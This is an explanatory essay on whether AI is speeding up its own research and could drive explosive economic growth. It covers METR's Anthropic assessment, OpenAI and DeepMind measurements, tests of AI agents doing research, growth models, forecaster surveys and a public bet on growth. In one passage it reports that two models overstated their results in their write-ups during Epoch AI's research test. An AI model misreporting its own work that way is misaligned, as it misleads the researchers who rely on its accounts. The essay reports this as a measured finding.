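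*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an earlier dispute, conducted mostly on a blog in 2008, about whether one project could leave everyone else behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk, expected that a few deep insights could let a single AI improve itself far beyond human ability, perhaps within weeks. The economist Robin Hanson expected progress to come from a great many smaller improvements across many organisations that copy and trade with one another.

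Suppose two companies both follow the equation's path with λ + φ = 1.5, one a month ahead of the other. After a year, the leader's software is 17 percent better than the follower's. After 1.9 years it is 3.4 times better, although the lead is still a month. If the follower can copy the leader's ideas, the gap stays much smaller.

Events so far fit Hanson's view better on this point. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's record on Epoch AI's index in about a week. But a handful of companies with general-purpose models now lead in most fields, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to a world of many specialised systems. The main disagreement is still open because no company has handed over all its research to AI.

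### Whether the gains would reach economics

Even if AI research accelerated sharply, AI would not necessarily become much better at economics. Chalmers separates the ability that improves itself, such as programming, from the abilities that people care about, such as solving social problems. The second kind grows explosively only if it rises with the first. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce most of AI's economic value. They show that narrow abilities could accelerate even if broad ones did not, for example because the broad ones need data that better algorithms can't replace.

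Progress in economics can be limited by how quickly new evidence arrives. An AI researcher can test a new algorithm thousands of times in a week, but an economist who wants to know how a minimum wage affects employment has to wait for governments to raise it and for employers to respond. If twenty US states raise theirs over the next five years, even an extremely intelligent AI will have only twenty new cases to study. Halving the uncertainty about the average effect usually takes about four times as many cases. Governments could run more experiments, but they rarely assign minimum wages at random, and the results would still take years.

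Chalmers suggests that an AI that is very good at designing systems could design one that is good at something else. For economics, the designer would need a way to tell which of two candidate systems gives better advice. It could test them on exams, published studies and short-term forecasts, but not on the long-term effects of policies that nobody has tried.

Still, AI could learn much more from existing data. Most tax, payroll and school records have never been carefully analysed for every question they could answer. A vast number of AI researchers could do that analysis, check old results and find policy changes that economists overlooked. Human economists reached their present level with no more data than this, so AI does not need new data to match them. But to do far better than them on questions that existing records cannot answer, it would have to wait for new evidence, as they do.

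## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The leading AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so researchers can start to measure the feedback loop that Good described. Based on figures published in the autumn of 2026, the pace of progress seems to have roughly doubled at Anthropic, risen slightly at OpenAI and stayed on trend at Google DeepMind.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

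METR estimated the doubling after studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, training budgets and staff surveys, and holding about fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of those involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

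The main published evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which METR gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the estimate was about 1.7 before it included Anthropic's latest internal models. Released models alone would therefore have shown less acceleration.

METR thinks AI caused most of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting human researchers and much less by working alone. It is confident that the computation used for training did not start growing faster, which would rule out one other explanation. But Anthropic could have hired more people, bought more data or run more experiments. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.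 METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. If a company gains 8 index points a year while it is behind its rivals and then 15, its pace has nearly doubled, but 15 is barely above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the best models of all companies. METR lists this possibility among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with the index's focus on tasks that a computer can check. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data.

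Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted METR's report of about 100 pages. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more details arrived. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the reasonable grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

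An earlier episode shows why access matters. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had already passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nothing in the public version was false, but its readers would have come away with a lower estimate.

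### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that from March to October the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on those that would take four to eight.

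The rates differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. These rates come from the November report and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of it.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
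| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Some of the improvement may not come from better models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If they learned to give agents more monitoring and less serving code, the average would rise even if every row of the table stayed the same. In the September data, the classifier also left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that data.

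Spending on agents has grown much faster than their success rate. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5 in May. Research doesn't necessarily go nearly seven times as fast as a result, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures.

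OpenAI asked 101 research staff what their teams would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of the team's headcount. A team of ten that would give up four people must think that six people with agents do about as much as ten without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Another poll suggests a larger gain: 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus a mid-career engineer's help. Both questions were hypothetical, so respondents may have answered carelessly.

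People still supply nearly all the main ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another thought people still have better judgement about which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

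OpenAI's models have improved only a little faster than the general trend. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, they have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. That is 17 percent faster, which is below the low end of METR's range for Anthropic.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November and reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind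 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Things may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely for any help that AI gives to its developers. The October report deserves more weight because it draws on an index and records of code changes.

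### Research questions with the human left out

A company's own figures mix the agent's ability with the skill of the people around it. Two tests in 2026 took those people away.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the main questions of two unpublished papers, which the original researchers had agreed to share. One question was how to control the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. Claude had six days, $3,000 of AI use and rented processors to write a paper on each. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

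Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They started with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but dropped them after tests on tiny or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They also asked for comments from AI reviewers, who found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have started again.

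Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Several members of the team are also known sceptics about explosive AI progress, as they acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. But the team published the logs where it could, and a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then.

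In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI used a task that is easier to score. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

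These failures are compatible with a real speed-up at Anthropic. An agent that picks poor questions and gives up too early does poor research on its own, but a person can choose the question, notice the weak dataset and send the agent back to do the engineering. But any such speed-up has not yet appeared in public records of better algorithms. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) followed seven such records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model. As of August, none showed a clear acceleration, although AI had contributed to two of them. By then, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had visibly sped up.

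### How a tenfold gain shrinks

Faster coding produces a smaller gain in research speed, which in turn produces a smaller gain in the growth of AI ability. For example, if a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on code and AI makes coding ten times as fast, those 16 hours become 1.6 and the same week's work takes 25.6 hours. The researcher is now 1.56 times as productive. Even instant coding would only raise this to 1.67, because the other 24 hours of work would remain.

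Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers do not create more of it. If people and computing power matter equally in the formula with σ = 1 from the theory of an intelligence explosion, research speeds up by a factor of √1.56, or about 1.25.

Better research is also only one source of better models. Training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make it three times as effective each year. Measured in doublings, algorithms therefore supply about 42 percent of progress, so speeding up algorithmic progress by a quarter makes overall progress 11 percent faster.

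| Quantity | Speed-up | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10x | |
| A researcher's whole job | 1.56x | 60% of the job is not coding |
| Research | 1.25x | The number of computers is the same |
| Growth in AI ability | 1.11x | 58% of growth comes from more training computation |

The same steps work for the companies' own figures. OpenAI's headcount answer implied that its researchers were about 1.7 times as productive, which would make AI ability grow 12 percent faster. The company's index suggests 17 percent. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff told METR in interviews and informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The square root of 12 is about 3.5. Algorithmic progress at 3.5 times its usual speed would make AI ability grow twice as fast, which matches METR's estimate.

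The match is closer than such a rough method could be expected to produce. If computing power counted for a quarter of research effort instead of half, a twelvefold gain would make AI ability grow 3.3 times as fast. The twelvefold figure is also hard to believe, because for someone to become 12 times as productive, AI would have to speed up at least eleven twelfths of the job, including the decisions that agents handled badly in the tests.

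People are poor judges of such gains. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and said that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. One difficulty is that people can confuse speed with value, which METR tried to separate in its own survey. Someone who used to make two charts for a paper and now makes twenty with AI is making charts much faster, but the paper may be only slightly better. Measurements of actual work have given much lower figures than surveys. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI. METR thinks that developers had become faster by early 2026, though its later data are too weak to show by how much.

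The amount of code a company produces is no better a guide. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its code output had risen eightfold. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed what this implies for researchers, though not all of his colleagues agree with the analysis. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most double their code output, because the other work would then fill all their time. An eightfold rise therefore means that people now write a lot of code they would not have bothered with before. In one version of the calculation, coding has become at least 23 times as fast, but an extra line of code is worth little. Researchers still gain, mostly because they have more time for other work.

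### Sixteen minutes or two hours

Naam's 80% horizons for real work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark scores imply. This gap suggests that benchmarks make AI look far better at research than it is. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected.

Some of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times skilled programmers, but a specialist in the field might finish up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a specialist, this alone would cut a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The messiness of real work could easily account for the rest.

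The obvious reply to Naam is that the companies' figures are rising too, and how fast they rise depends on the success rate one asks for. METR's curve, fitted to OpenAI's four success rates with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

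The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's own tests, but the 80% horizon barely changed. So agents have become much better at long tasks but are still unreliable at short ones, perhaps because vague instructions and faulty tools can cause failures on tasks of any length. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

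Which horizon matters depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a three-hour task. A researcher who can check the result in 15 minutes avoids an hour and a half of work on average, for a net saving of 75 minutes. If checking takes two hours, the researcher would do better without the agent. OpenAI's staff complain that agents' work often looks finished but needs close review, so the second case must be fairly common for them. It would be even more common in economics, where a table can look normal even though it is based on a wrong assumption.

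Naam also doubts that the feedback can sustain itself, and estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 60 percent of the required strength. The difference matters even if the feedback cannot sustain itself. If AI supplies 60 percent of what is needed, more staff and computers have to supply only the other 40 percent, so the same growth in staff and computers produces 2.5 times as much progress. On Naam's estimate, AI supplies a tenth to a fifth of what is needed, and progress settles at 1.1 to 1.25 times its old pace.

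METR's estimate for Anthropic is closer to the first of these figures, and OpenAI's index fits the second. In both cases AI research speeds up and then stays at the new speed, unless the feedback keeps getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. By the same arithmetic, progress would be ten times as fast if the feedback reached 90 percent of the required strength.

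## Whether the economy could grow explosively

An acceleration in AI research would matter far more if it spread to the rest of the economy. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a pace that electricity and computers barely changed. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles about every 2.6 years. Sceptical economists accept that standard growth theory allows growth this fast, but they doubt that a real economy would meet its conditions.

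### How machines could remove the limits on growth

Economists usually explain an economy's output by its capital (machines, buildings and software), labour and technology. An economy can use part of its output to build more capital, but each extra machine adds less than the last if the number of workers stays the same. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from its second oven and almost nothing from its twentieth.

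If AI and robots could do the bakers' work, the owner could buy more bakers along with the ovens, and output would rise in step with the stock of machines. Suppose that $3 worth of machines produces $1 of output a year, that owners spend a quarter of output on new machines, and that 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. New machines add 8.3 percent to the stock, so it grows by 3.3 percent a year. That is steady but unremarkable. Growth speeds up only if the machines also get better:

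| Yearly output from $3 of machines | New machines, as a share of the stock | Growth after wear |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| $2 | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| $4 | 33.3% | 28.3% |
| $8 | 66.7% | 61.7% |

Growth could keep accelerating if machines did research as well as production, since a bigger economy could afford more AI researchers, who would design better machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which automating both production and research has this effect.

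A similar feedback loop may have sped up growth before. World output has grown much faster in recent centuries than it did thousands of years ago, and Davidson attributes this partly to labour, which used to grow with output. More food supported more people, who had more ideas about how to produce food. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on more of them.

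In the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*, the economist Anton Korinek describes a model that adds two feedback loops to the software one, for better hardware and for technology in general. Korinek thinks the threshold for explosive growth is closer than most economists' models suggest. But small changes to such models can reverse their predictions. GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* describes a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which full automation can lead to a growth singularity. In a similar model from 2020, living standards keep falling because a shrinking population produces fewer and fewer ideas.

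### Why the hardest tasks matter most

Aghion and the two Joneses also gave the main argument against explosive growth, which is that the economy depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Jones (2026) compares these tasks to the weakest link in a chain (*AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*).

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, half of whom design houses and half of whom build them. Every house needs the same amount of each kind of work. If AI does the design work, all 100 workers can build, and the firm completes twice as many houses. Further improvements in the AI's design ability would not increase the number of houses, because the firm has no more workers to move into building.

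The table shows the same reasoning applied to a whole economy, assuming a fixed number of workers and no way to replace one kind of task with another. The last two columns show the gain spread over the time automation takes.

| Share of work that becomes nearly free | Output | Added growth per year if it takes 20 years | Added growth per year if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.1% | 4.6% |
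| 50% | 2x | 3.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 10x | 12% | 58% |
| 99% | 100x | 26% | 151% |

With weak links, growth therefore depends on how fast the remaining human share of work shrinks. Each halving of that share doubles output, so output has no permanent ceiling. Even if machines took over 99 percent of all work within twenty years, growth would fall just short of Davidson's 30 percent. Growth would be faster if customers could switch to things that AI makes cheaply, such as factory-built houses that need little work on site.

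Jones thinks annual growth could exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but he expects this to take decades, even though he accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on Jones's article. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, which contacted him only after he had finished the article.

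Some models produce much faster growth from partial automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its simulation may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though explosive growth, above 30 percent a year, requires automating 50 to 70 percent. This can be consistent with the arithmetic of weak links, since automating 30 percent of work raises output by 43 percent in the simple case above, which is 20 percent a year if it happens over two years. Growth would then slow unless automation continued at that pace.

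The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), by Ian Goldin of Oxford, uses similar arithmetic to dismiss a boom. Goldin argues that AI could boost manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the US and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20 percent. If the sectors' outputs had to stay in fixed proportions, the gain would be only about 11 percent, because doubling productivity in a fifth of the economy frees only a tenth of its workers. The choice of sectors is the weak point, since Goldin's own research group estimates that up to half of US and British jobs are vulnerable to automation. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on research.

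### What else would have to go right

People at AI companies often predict double-digit growth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that Clark declared "the singularity is here" in October and described an extreme scenario from the company's economists, in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is an average of 9.4 percent a year over four years, or less if the figures include inflation, which is still far below 30 percent.

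Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think AI's capabilities are already exploding, but consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated.
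- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the economy's value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The condition about spending is another form of the weak-link argument. If AI makes software and legal advice nearly free, people may spend the savings on things that machines cannot supply, such as land or the company of other people. A discussion with Imas and Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast gives the example of customers who want a ballerina or barista to be human. If such services took up most spending, rapid growth elsewhere would add little to overall growth. Nobody knows how much human service people would buy if machines offered the same thing for a hundredth of the price.

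Weak demand seems a less serious obstacle. Workers who lose their wages cannot buy much, but the owners of the machines could spend their earnings or invest them in more machines. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

Moll and Imas also suggest that people should first ask how much richer they expect to be in fifteen years, then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, which would make people a hundred times as rich in thirty years. This exercise shows how large the claims of explosive growth are, but it is weak evidence against them, because people's sense of a plausible income comes from the slow growth they have lived through.

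Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached their roughly even odds of explosive growth by reviewing the arguments on both sides. Their main argument in favour is that if AI could replace human labour, the economy could add workers as fast as it adds machines. They weigh this against regulation, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and physical limits.

Physical limits must stop explosive growth eventually, but perhaps not soon. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people now use. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would take about 35 years to reach that limit. Long before then, the economy would need power stations and factories that take years to build and often need a permit. Regulation and construction times are therefore much more likely than the laws of physics to prevent explosive growth by 2046.

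Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will set the pace. Their example is medicine. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, and AI made discovery instant, the eight years of testing would remain, so the process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

Kapoor and colleagues go further than many sceptics and ask whether regulators could make testing faster too, for instance by accepting some computer simulations. If regulators cut testing to two years, the whole process would be six times as fast as it is now. Institutions can change, but they need evidence that the change is safe, and gathering that evidence also takes time.

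### Looking for signs in the data

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed in 2021 to look for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. *Eureka all day long* quotes his description of an economy in a singularity as "information produced by information capital, which is produced by information". If computers were starting to replace other inputs on that scale, then well before output shot up, information technology should take a growing share of spending, capital owners should receive a growing share of income, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found most of these signs missing and concluded that a singularity was not near.

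Nordhaus's data predate ChatGPT, so they cannot settle the question now, but total output still shows no clear acceleration. Karger and colleagues put US growth over the five years to 2025 at 2.4 percent a year, an ordinary rate. We would expect this whether AI will have little effect or is about to have a large one, because the most capable systems are less than a year old.

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin focuses on computing's share of spending. He considers the crucial number to be the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. Quiggin thinks the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant.

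Even an elasticity of demand slightly above or below 1 has a large effect on spending when prices fall as fast as they do in computing. If the price drops to a tenth and the elasticity is 1.2, people buy about 16 times as much and spending rises by 58 percent. After three such drops, spending is four times as high. With an elasticity of 0.8, the same three drops cut spending to a quarter. In the first case, AI could take over the economy. In the second, it would transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics, and investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. Quiggin finds the second case a little more plausible at present but thinks nobody can be sure.

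The past elasticity of demand for computing may be a poor guide to its future elasticity. Businesses buy a computer that runs spreadsheets out of their office equipment budget, but they could spend an accountant's salary on an AI that can do the accountant's whole job. Demand for computing could therefore jump once AI became reliable enough to work alone.

Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reprints a 2005 review of a book by Ray Kurzweil. The review makes the weak-link argument with an everyday example. The book took six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as it would have taken Quiggin's great-grandfather to get one by steamship, but anyone could download many other books within minutes. The example is twenty years old, but sending a parcel across an ocean still requires physical transport, which a faster computer cannot provide.

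GDP might also be a poor measure of how much AI changes. It counts goods at their market prices, so something that becomes almost free soon adds almost nothing to GDP, however useful it is. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that people choosing between two futures should often prefer the one with slower GDP growth. Slow measured growth would therefore not prove that AI had changed little, though it would mean that growth had not been explosive in the sense economists use.

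### What economists and forecasters expect

The most thorough survey of these questions, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked economists, AI specialists from industry and policy organisations, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy. Respondents made each forecast first on their own assumptions, then under slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, similar to those in the first LEAP survey. In the moderate scenario, AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. The rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any home or factory.

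Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in the five years before 2050.

| Group | Respondents | On their own assumptions | Under rapid progress | 80% range under rapid progress |
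|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI specialists | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the expert groups' overall forecast for growth under rapid progress as about 4 percent, which is a large change by ordinary standards. The economists' 3.5 percent would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than their 2.5 percent would. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 to 55 percent, with AI causing half the fall, or about 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of all wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

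The survey closed before most of the evidence of faster AI progress in 2026 came out, so 14 percent may now be too low. A higher figure would change the economists' median forecast little, because it rose by only one percentage point when they took rapid progress as certain. Karger and colleagues report that economists expected slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict to hold growth back. Several pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. That record is a good reason for caution, but it comes entirely from economies without machines that could do nearly all their work.

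Differing views about AI's capabilities explain very little of the spread in these forecasts. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3 percent of the total variation in forecasts of growth up to 2030, while disagreement within each scenario accounted for 16.1 percent. This is evidence against the common belief that economists would expect explosive growth if they took AI progress seriously. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups start from different beliefs about how the world changes, which could explain why neither has persuaded the other.

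However, the survey is not a very good test of this. The growth forecasts for 2030 cover the years 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so the economy would have almost no time to respond. The forecasts for 2050 look twenty years past the scenarios, and Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), by a superforecaster who took part, objects that the scenarios specify only what AI can do in 2030. One respondent may assume that progress then stops, and another that AI replaces most human labour a few years later. The survey would record this as a disagreement about economic effects, although the two respondents disagree about what AI will be able to do in the 2030s and 2040s.

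The blogger's own forecast was growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times as large. The blogger argues that AI could start and run new companies, which would not have to wait for older firms to reorganise or for workers to learn new skills. This is a reasonable answer to part of the economists' case, since adoption has been slow in the past largely because people had to change how they worked. New companies would do less to shorten drug trials or speed up building permits, and customers would have to trust them.

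Bayesian Investor also suspects that the AI specialists who took part were unusually cautious. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it. Specialists who thought their work was about to transform the world may have been too busy to take part. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' answers for experience and location, which made little difference, but they could not adjust for the opinions of people who did not answer.

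A later survey gave somewhat higher figures. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the LEAP panel's answers from June and July 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. If rapid progress has a 14 percent chance, as economists estimated, the chance of both rapid progress and growth of at least 10 percent is 1.4 percent. The total chance of such growth must be higher, because AI could also progress moderately until 2030 and much faster afterwards.

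### What investors and bettors expect

Karger and colleagues paid respondents for taking part and gave prizes for good explanations, so nobody lost money by making a bad forecast. Investors do lose money when they forecast badly. If they expected explosive growth soon, interest rates should be very high, because people who expect to be much richer have little reason to save and good reason to borrow.

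Economists often estimate how expected growth affects interest rates with a formula called the Ramsey rule. If each doubling of income halves the value of an extra dollar, the interest rate after inflation is roughly the expected growth rate plus a small amount for impatience. With 1 percent for impatience, 2 percent growth implies a 3 percent rate, and 15 percent growth implies 16 percent. A bond that pays $100 in twenty years, adjusted for inflation, would cost about $55 in the first case and $5 in the second. Anyone sure of explosive growth could make a large profit by betting against such bonds.

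Interest rates have gone up, but nowhere near that far. Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who blames AI companies' spending for part of the rise. Borrowing to build data centres pushes up rates whether or not the investment pays off, so the rise is weak evidence that investors expect explosive growth.

Bond prices are much less informative about modest probabilities. Suppose investors think there is a 20 percent chance that everyone will be so rich in twenty years that an extra $100 will be worth almost nothing to them. That would cut what they would pay for the bond by about a fifth, to $44, and raise the interest rate only from 3 to about 4 percent. Government borrowing and many other things can also move rates by one percentage point. So today's rates show that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but not whether they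 think its probability is 2 percent or 20 percent.

Five people made a public bet in August 2026 that bears more directly on the probability of explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), on Benjamin Moll's website, sets out the terms. William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 each against Albanie and Cohen. All the amounts will rise with inflation.

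The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person, after inflation, is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. At the usual 2 percent a year, such a rise takes about seven years. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that recoveries from recessions don't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then returned to 99 within a year, it would have grown by 16 percent, but the fast-growth side would need 115 to win. Under the terms, only human beings count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

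The odds of four to one imply a 20 percent chance of fast growth, but the bettors don't have to believe that figure. Those betting on fast growth profit on average if the true chance is above 20 percent, and those betting against it profit if the chance is lower, so Moll may think it is 1 percent. The bettors have also set no money aside and rely on one another's reputations.

Moll and Ho could win the bet even if the economy changed greatly, in a way that neither side usually forecasts. They would still win if output per person grew by 10 percent a year from 2030, which is far faster than the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. At that rate, output per person would double in a little over seven years.

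## How past AI timelines have been judged

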